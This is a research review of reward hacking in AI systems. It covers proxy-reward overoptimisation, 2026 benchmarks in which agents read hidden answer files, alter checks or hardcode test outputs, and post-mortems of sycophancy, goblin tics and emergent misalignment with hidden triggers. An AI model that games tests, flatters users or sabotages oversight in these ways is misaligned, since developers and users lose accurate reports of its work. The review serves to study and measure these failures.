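In one of the traffic tasks, cars on a slip road have to join a busy highway. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, while the proxy is higher when the average speed is higher, which seems equivalent.

Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars on the highway a little. Agents above a certain network size stopped their cars on the slip road and stayed there. This scored well because the proxy was average speed. As a made-up example, suppose 20 cars are travelling on the highway at 20 metres a second, and would slow to 15 if the agent's car joined them. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 15. If it stops, the average is 19, even with one car at zero. Over a kilometre, merging gives everyone a journey of 67 seconds.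 Stopping lets the other 20 drivers finish in 50 seconds, but once the agent's passenger has waited ten minutes, the average journey is 76 seconds and still growing.

Pan and colleagues call an abrupt change like this a phase transition. Parking on the slip road is a different strategy from merging, and someone who had extrapolated from the smaller agents alone would have expected the larger ones to merge more skilfully instead.

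As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases. In one version of Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. However, some agents found a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while time kept passing, so they were rewarded for surviving without shooting.

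Other experiments made agents more capable without enlarging the network. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, better information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although enlarging the network had caused no problem with the same proxy. A proxy that works under one kind of added capability may therefore fail under another. Each of these experiments used a single task, so they don't show how common this is.

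Some of the failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The researchers called this a failure because they had chosen cost as the true reward, but a doctor might call it a success. The highway proxy was also unusually bad, because it was the only one in the four environments that correlated negatively with the true reward. But agents also exploited proxies with a strong positive correlation, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have been enough.

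Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. A detector that guessed would rank a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 50 per cent of the time. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 per cent on this measure on at least one task.

### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found much smoother behaviour in language models. Their experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

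They measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in gold score followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. Both depend on the proxy model and the method.

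In the best-of-*n* formula with illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.90, and picking the best of 100 raises it by 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, then falls to 1.16 with 60,000. If β is 0.4, as it might be for a worse proxy, the gain peaks at 0.63 with only about 12 answers, and with 60,000 the gold score is 0.84 below its starting value. In general, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so doubling β halves the maximum gain.

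The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes forecast the average damage from overoptimisation. But the forecast applies to one setup and would not reveal a flaw too rare to appear among 60,000 answers. The researchers couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

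Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so a more capable evaluator withstood more optimisation. Making the optimised model more capable had little effect. A model with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and gold scores peaked at nearly the same *d*. This differs from the highway result, but comparing only two sizes can easily miss a threshold. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

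Later work confirms the rise and fall but shows that larger evaluators are not always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion weights on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the evaluator. The models preferred the good answer between 68 and 84 per cent of the time, and the 20-billion-weight model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. The OpenAI researchers had varied size while keeping the design and training data the same. Reward models from different developers also differ in design and training data, and those differences can outweigh the effect of size.

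### Agents that could have done the work honestly

Language-model agents have many more unintended routes to a goal because they can read files and run programs. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often agents take such routes when an honest solution exists. The tasks involve building data pipelines, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. The prompt gives the agent the task and does not mention cheating. One program checks the answer against hidden data, and another searches the record of the agent's actions for exploits, such as using answer data left on the computer, altering the checks or faking the output of a skipped step. Thaman arranged the files as public benchmarks usually do and planted no special weaknesses.

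Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from zero, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Ability explains little of this variation, as the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is only 0.26. Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 per cent, and never exploited a standard task. OpenAI's o3 was almost as successful, at 87.9 per cent, but exploited 11.8 per cent of the time.

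The kind of training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 per cent. All their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised exploit rates in a set of eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Increasing the amount of reasoning had only a weak effect.

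Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate of exploitation. Claude models are also trained with it, yet they had the lowest rates in both studies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 3.9 per cent of the time, and the newer, more successful Sonnet 4.5 did not exploit the standard tasks at all.

Thaman's smallest figures should be read with caution because they don't fit the design he describes. Each model attempted about 60 separately scored steps in each family of tasks, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.7 per cent, but the paper gives rates as low as 0.3 per cent for a family. The difference between V3 and R1-Zero is large enough that this problem doesn't undermine it, but the ranking of models with rates near zero means little.

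In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted unintended routes to the goal so that a program could detect every use of them. They gave the agent access to a set of files in 21 text games, including Wordle, sudoku and several negotiations. In single-player games, the files might contain the answer, or the rules might contain a bug. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

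Twelve models used a planted route in an average of 17.2 per cent of runs, each consisting of three games. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 8.5 per cent, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, 28.5 per cent. Rates also differed widely between routes. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but opened the answer file in only 10 per cent. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but triggered a bug in the rules in 28 per cent of runs.

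Ability again explains little of the variation in hack rates. The correlation between a model's hack rate and its win rate in the games it didn't hack is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest model. This win rate is an imperfect measure of ability, because the games it leaves out may have been the hardest ones.

An action detected with certainty is also not necessarily cheating. The prompts gave the agent access to the files and did not tell it to leave any alone, so it might have opened one out of thoroughness. A weak model could trigger a bug in the rules just by making an illegal move. Roth and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that most hacks were deliberate, because models often described the exploit in their reasoning before using it.

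### When a hidden test measures skill

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models hack less. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked in combination, as the specification required. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

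All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between a model's visible and hidden scores was close to 100 minus its hidden score. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but this shows little more than that they write better programs. One database program handled every type of query separately and failed when a query combined them, so it passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The 65-point gap came from poor design rather than an attempt to cheat. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures like this were much more common.

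The gap is still useful to a developer who has only the visible tests, because it measures how much those tests overstate the program's quality. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One of the rare deliberate exploits came from an agent with the task of writing a compiler. It first produced a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden tests. Later in the same search, it produced a program that merely stored the expected results of the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whatever scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

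More searching didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Tests can guide an agent towards the right design only if the agent is able to produce that design.

### Opposite results from larger models

Comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in many other ways. Two studies from 2026 varied model size within one family, and their results suggest opposite effects.

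Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion weights to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. They deliberately used a poor reward, which checked the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model, acting as judge, classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's replies as reward hacking, then 33.2, 19.1 and 18.3 per cent as size increased. A reward that also compared replies with a reference answer lowered the rate at every size, to 11.9 per cent for the largest model. Still, with the poor reward, the judge rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's replies as worse than its replies before reinforcement learning.

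*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the reverse, with the hack rate in its training environment rising from 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 48 per cent with 7 billion and 65 per cent with 14 billion. The paper describes this as a threshold, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but gradual rise.

The most likely explanation is that the studies offered different kinds of exploit. Refusing every question is easy, so even the smallest image model could do it, and extra size mainly improved the models' honest answers. In the other study, the exploit seems to have required some understanding of how the evaluator differed from the real goal. The researchers probed for this understanding and found very little in the smallest model, which scored 0.10, compared with 0.62 and 0.78 for the larger ones. In that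 environment, extra size made the exploit possible. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models both an easy exploit and a difficult one.

The training algorithm can also change how model size affects hacking, even when the models and the reward are the same. Yao and colleagues ran an extreme test that rewarded only one exact phrase of refusal. With an algorithm called DAPO, the hack rate fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion weights to 45.5 per cent at 8 billion. With another, RLOO, it stayed at 67 to 68 per cent regardless of size.

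### Propensity and reach

A system's exploit rate depends on its reach, meaning which unintended routes it can find and carry out, and its propensity, meaning how often it takes a route available to it. Suppose a weak model can find and use an exploit in 20 per cent of tasks and does so in half of those tasks. Its exploit rate is 10 per cent. A stronger model can find and use an exploit in 80 per cent of tasks but does so in only 5 per cent of those, so its exploit rate is 4 per cent. The stronger model is safer at present, but its reach is four times as great. If further training raised its propensity to one half, its exploit rate would be 40 per cent.

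Roth and colleagues came close to separating the two when they varied how hard it was to find the answer to a Wordle game. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the answer file was. At the hardest, the file was encoded and hidden among many others. Agents opened the file less often as it became harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened it in every run at the easiest level and in no run at any other. Anyone who had seen only the harder levels would have concluded that these models don't cheat, when they had just not found the file. At the easiest level, though, a model could reasonably take being told where the file is as permission to read it.

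A model's ability to exploit its evaluator and its tendency to do so can also move in opposite directions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that training models to follow instructions seemed to improve their understanding of the evaluator, while the safe habits they had learned partly kept them from using that understanding. A low exploit rate in such a model reflects restraint and does not show whether the model could exploit the evaluator.

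Thaman's benchmark measures a combination of capability and propensity, although he describes it as a measure of propensity. A model that never notices the leftover answers gets the same score as one that notices them and leaves them alone. His experiment with better security is easier to interpret. He restricted access to files, protected the checking programs and verified each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and models still solved almost as many tasks honestly. The models did not change, so the improvement came from closing routes to exploits, and there is no reason to expect it in an environment where those routes are open.

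In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) counted models' attempts to find official repairs in an environment where none could succeed. He gave eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. He had removed the official repairs from the projects' history and blocked internet access. Each model tried each task three times. Nearly all of them looked for the official repair, at first in the project's records and sometimes across the whole disk.

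The models differed a great deal. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, two MiniMax models searched in nine. Kimi K2.7 Code did nothing suspicious except look up installed packages in a task about repairing a build failure, which Gui accepts as ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 likewise did nothing else of note on any of the 20 tasks. Because success was impossible, better exploit skills cannot explain these differences. Knowledge may still partly explain them, since a model has to know where a repair might be before it can look there.

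Gui argues that models learned the habit as a shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments that did leak the answer, and that they keep trying it where nothing leaks. This fits the similar sequences of actions he saw in models from different companies. But he had no access to their training, and a model might instead have worked out where to look from general knowledge of how such tests are built. One DeepSeek model did reason this way. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train some copies of a model in environments that leak the answer and others in environments that don't, and compare them.

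### Difficulty and persistence

Gui's models searched more on tasks at the edge of their ability. The two tasks that prompted no searching were correcting an email address and adding a label for an image format. He measured difficulty by how much a model's score varied between attempts. This identifies tasks that models sometimes solve, but it can't distinguish a task they always solve from one they always fail. He also chose tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking, so the amount of searching he saw is not typical of programming in general.

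Thaman has more direct evidence. He made harder versions of his tasks by adding data, distractions and tighter limits, while leaving the same exploits available. Honest solutions took a median of 23 actions, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8 per cent. Chance could explain the change for Sonnet alone, but not a rise in all 13 models. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern for most of the models they tested when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

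Differences in how hard the tasks are for each model could explain some of the conflicting results. A stronger model finds any given task easier, so it has less to gain from an exploit and would look more honest on a fixed set of tasks. But people give stronger models harder work, and a model working at the edge of its ability may exploit as often as its weaker predecessor did on easier work. To test this, an experiment would have to raise task difficulty in step with model ability.

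The rate of reward hacking evidently depends on the kind of shortcut available as well as on the difficulty of the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1 per cent of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell when the data set was larger, perhaps because more data made the task easier to solve honestly. Yet it was lowest, at 16.3 per cent, in a task whose data contained no real pattern to learn, so that an honest attempt could hardly succeed. It was 82.5 per cent when the same entities appeared in both the training and test data.

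Instructions reduce hacking only somewhat. A prompt stressing valid methods lowered *BAITBENCH*'s average hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with that prompt. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them for every model they tested without eliminating them. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less when told this.

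Once an agent has used an exploit, it tends to use it again. Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering earlier games. The first hack often came only after several games, but from then on the model almost always hacked. They call this behaviour addictive, but their evidence doesn't establish that. An agent that has found the answer file knows where to look next time, so it is more able to hack even if it is no more inclined to. The runs with a first hack are also those in which the agent was more inclined to hack to begin with. Erasing the agent's memory of where the file is, but not of having used it, would help to separate these effects.

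When Thaman linked steps into chains of up to seven, exploit rates stayed low for short chains, jumped at the fifth step and then levelled off. Longer chains offer more opportunities, so exploit rates would rise even at a constant rate per step, but the rise would be gradual. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the agent cannot check for itself. If so, the loss of feedback mattered more than the length of the task. Testing long chains in which the agent can check every step would settle the matter, but he did not do this.

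### Why the rates cannot be pooled

No study yet isolates the effect of capability on the propensity to use exploits. Researchers would need models that differ in ability but were otherwise trained identically. They would have to confirm that each model could carry out the exploit when asked, make the honest task equally difficult for each, and count how often each used the exploit unasked. Existing experiments each meet some of these conditions. Yao and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family but did not equalise difficulty. Thaman did vary difficulty, but across models with very different training.

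Combining the existing studies would not fill the gap, because they count different things.

| Study | One observation | What counts as a hack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Mostly one step of a task | An exploit in the record of actions | 0 to 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | Three games in a row | Any use of a planted route | 8.5 to 28.5% |
| *BAITBENCH* | One submitted solution | The verdict of a judge | 57.1% overall |
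| Yao and colleagues | One reply about an image | The verdict of a larger model | 18.3 to 42.6% with the poor reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | One program | Visible score minus hidden score | A gap of up to 100 points |

The unit over which exploits are counted can alone reverse a comparison. OpenAI's o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8 per cent in Thaman's benchmark and 16 per cent in the games used by Roth and colleagues, so it seems to have hacked more in the games. But if each of three steps carried an independent 11.8 per cent chance of an exploit, the chance of at least one would be 31 per cent. The tasks and available routes also differ, so neither figure corrects the other.

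In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to calculate a combined effect for this sort of reason. When two protocols differ enough, they estimate different quantities, and averaging their results gives an estimate of neither. Benchmark designers also choose how many exploits to offer and how tempting to make them. If *BAITBENCH* had included more tasks without a real pattern in the data, its overall rate would have been lower with the same models.

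Comparisons within a single benchmark avoid most of these problems. Thaman found that harder tasks raised the exploit rate for every model. This finding does not depend on whether 11.8 per cent is the right figure for o3, because both sides of the comparison used the same tasks, tools and definition of an exploit.

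## Post-mortems of training defects and the experiments that explain them

In a few post-mortems, developers have traced a strange behaviour to a mistake in training. These post-mortems are better evidence of how a model came to take an unintended route than benchmarks, which can measure only how often it does so. Developers choose which failures to publish, so these cases are not a representative sample, but they include details that no outsider could have obtained.

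### A sign error that left the grammar intact

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an early attempt to train a language model on human judgements. The OpenAI team used GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights. One task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. Hired labellers picked the best of four continuations, and GPT-2 learned from their choices by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the usual penalty for straying from the original model. Each continuation earned

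R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, and ρ is the probability the original model gives it. The penalty is large for gibberish because the original model would almost never have written it.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R would have turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and GPT-2 would have learned to write gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The account makes sense if these two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, which therefore kept working, while the reward model's score stayed reversed. Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference:

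| Continuation | r | Penalty | Correct code: r − penalty | All of R reversed: −r + penalty | With the bug: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 0 | **2** | −2 | −2 |
| Fluent and obscene | −4 | 0 | −4 | 4 | **4** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 6 | −7 | **7** | −5 |

The labellers' instructions determined what kind of bad text GPT-2 wrote. The team had told them to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. The bug reversed the score, so these continuations scored highest, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. A reward model that was better at recognising what people disliked would have steered GPT-2 towards it more accurately.

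The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. The cause was a wrong sign in the code, which was easy to confirm, and a new run with the correct sign would not have the error. Ziegler and his co-authors suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, a labeller could have stopped the run while the researchers slept.

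The same project had another failure, which involved no bug. When GPT-2 learned to summarise articles and Reddit posts, it mostly copied whole sentences. The labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the labellers' preference to working quickly, since a copied sentence is easy to check. The copying was harder to recognise as a failure than the obscene output because it scored well on every measure that relied on the labellers.

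### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a mild oddity that lasted for months. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to check for those too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, and they did not find the cause.

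Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", came with instructions to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

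The Nerdy instructions could explain some whimsy, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Because the comparison was within tasks, the difference can't be due to the words appearing more often in easier tasks. The answers containing them might also have been wittier in other ways, but training would still have reinforced the words as well as the wit.

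OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from one in 100 to three in 100, the share of other answers might have risen from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can carry over to another.

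Reused training data probably made this worse. Developers often collect a model's answers and train later models to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. If the collected answers mention goblins often, the next model starts out with a stronger habit of mentioning them, and its answers add even more goblins to the next collection. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

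OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after first measuring the problem, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit there, which did not remove it from the model's weights.

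There is strong evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but the evidence for the loop is weaker because OpenAI reports no comparison between a model trained on the goblin examples and one trained without them. The loop would produce a rise like the one in GPT-5.5, but the faulty reward might also have contributed, since training had started before the repair.

### An update that flattered its users

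An earlier failure at OpenAI was more serious, though the company reversed it within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

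Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's report to a good post-mortem of a service outage, and thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the metrics. The user trial was also a poor check for sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a trial just as they do in training.

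The cause is less certain than in the goblin case. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model sycophantic. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

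A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on any signal that favours agreeableness, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one such signal has 15 per cent of the weight and the main reward has the rest, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.645, so developers who tested each signal alone would see no problem. If a second such signal takes another 15 per cent from the main reward, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65.

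To confirm this explanation, OpenAI could have retrained the model with one change left out at a time, but it reported no such experiment. Restoring the old version still fixed the problem because it removed every change at once. Users will still tend to reward flattery, so training later models on their ratings will push those models towards it too. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over behavioural problems, even when trial results look good.

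### Correct working and a wrong answer

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes computed one answer and wrote another. The model's *System Card* (2026) quotes an attempt to find the area of a triangle, in which the model worked out several times that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48. It complained that it was doing this by accident and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final reply showed correct working that led to 24, then gave the answer as 48.

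Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". It noticed the behaviour while reviewing training data and had also seen it in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The answer key for the triangle problem was wrong, so reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for answering 48, while correctly marked problems had rewarded it for sound reasoning. The two kinds of training conflicted on this problem, and the model gave the answer it had memorised.

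Two kinds of evidence support this account. First, Anthropic often found thrashing on problems whose answer keys were wrong. Second, researchers examined the model's internal activity while it worked on the triangle. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another and the output. The graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. The wrong answer key is the firmest evidence because it is documented and doesn't depend on interpreting the model's activity. It remains unclear how many wrong keys led to thrashing and how often thrashing occurred without one.

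The system card does not give how long it took to find the cause, and it describes no fix. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training. That expectation is reasonable, since few users will ask a question for which the model memorised a wrong answer, though the model presumably still has those answers memorised.

### Narrow training with wide effects

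In these cases developers started with a behaviour and looked for its cause. Researchers can also put a defect into the training data on purpose and see what behaviour results. In 2025, Jan Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to about 6,000 requests for code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

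*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control conditions. In one, the model learned from secure answers to the same requests. In the other, it learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second result shows that insecure code alone could not have caused the effect, and that it mattered whether the code betrayed the user or did what the user had asked.

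In the best-known result, the insecure model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled a coding task. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 20 per cent figure therefore exaggerates how often such a model misbehaves, but the effect is real, because it did not appear in the controls.

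Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure-code training reduced alignment in all four of the large models it tested. But smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on other data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers were then misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent after training on good advice.

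Stopping training early can prevent emergent misalignment. After eight of its 40 training steps, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code with no detectable misalignment, but it became misaligned in later steps. Five of the seven affected runs had a safe stopping point that kept at least 90 per cent of the skill, so Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable product of overtraining. The method works only if developers test for misalignment during training, and its reliability depends on the quality of those tests.

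Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect answers in one subject and found that it became misaligned in others. In the earlier experiments, models imitated thousands of harmful answers and might have copied subtle traces of malice from their wording. This result rules out that explanation, because a reward is a single number with no wording to copy. The researchers inferred that the tendency was already easy to bring out of the model.

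### What models learn when they learn to cheat

Many developers train models on tests with exploitable flaws, though few would deliberately train one on insecure code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and his co-authors at Anthropic studied what else models learn when they learn to exploit flawed tests, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks open to reward hacking. The models that learned to hack also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research.

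MacDiarmid's team then told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic has begun using it in training Claude. It does not prevent the hacking. MacDiarmid's team proposed that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the association. This is consistent with the original experiment, in which training on insecure code caused far less misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code.

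An independent experiment supports both findings. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests to the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The model could pass by, for instance, ending the program before the tests ran or writing the expected outputs into its code. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculated models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never hacked. The instructions included hints about the exploits, so the experiment tests the consequences of hacking, not whether a model would discover it unaided.

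The results vary, evidently depending on the model, the tasks and what the researchers measure. Jose and Stastny note another replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in the models tested. In OpenAI's preliminary experiment on real coding tasks, a model that learned to hack still scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

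Some repairs leave the problem in place but make it harder to find. When MacDiarmid's team gave the hacking models ordinary safety training, misalignment disappeared in conversation, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the models worked as agents. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25 per cent when they asked it to format its answers as Python code.

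The trigger can be almost anything that resembles the training data. In another experiment, Dubiński's group trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model answered general questions normally. None of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The group also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculating instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but some did under the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. A tester who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to think of either trigger.

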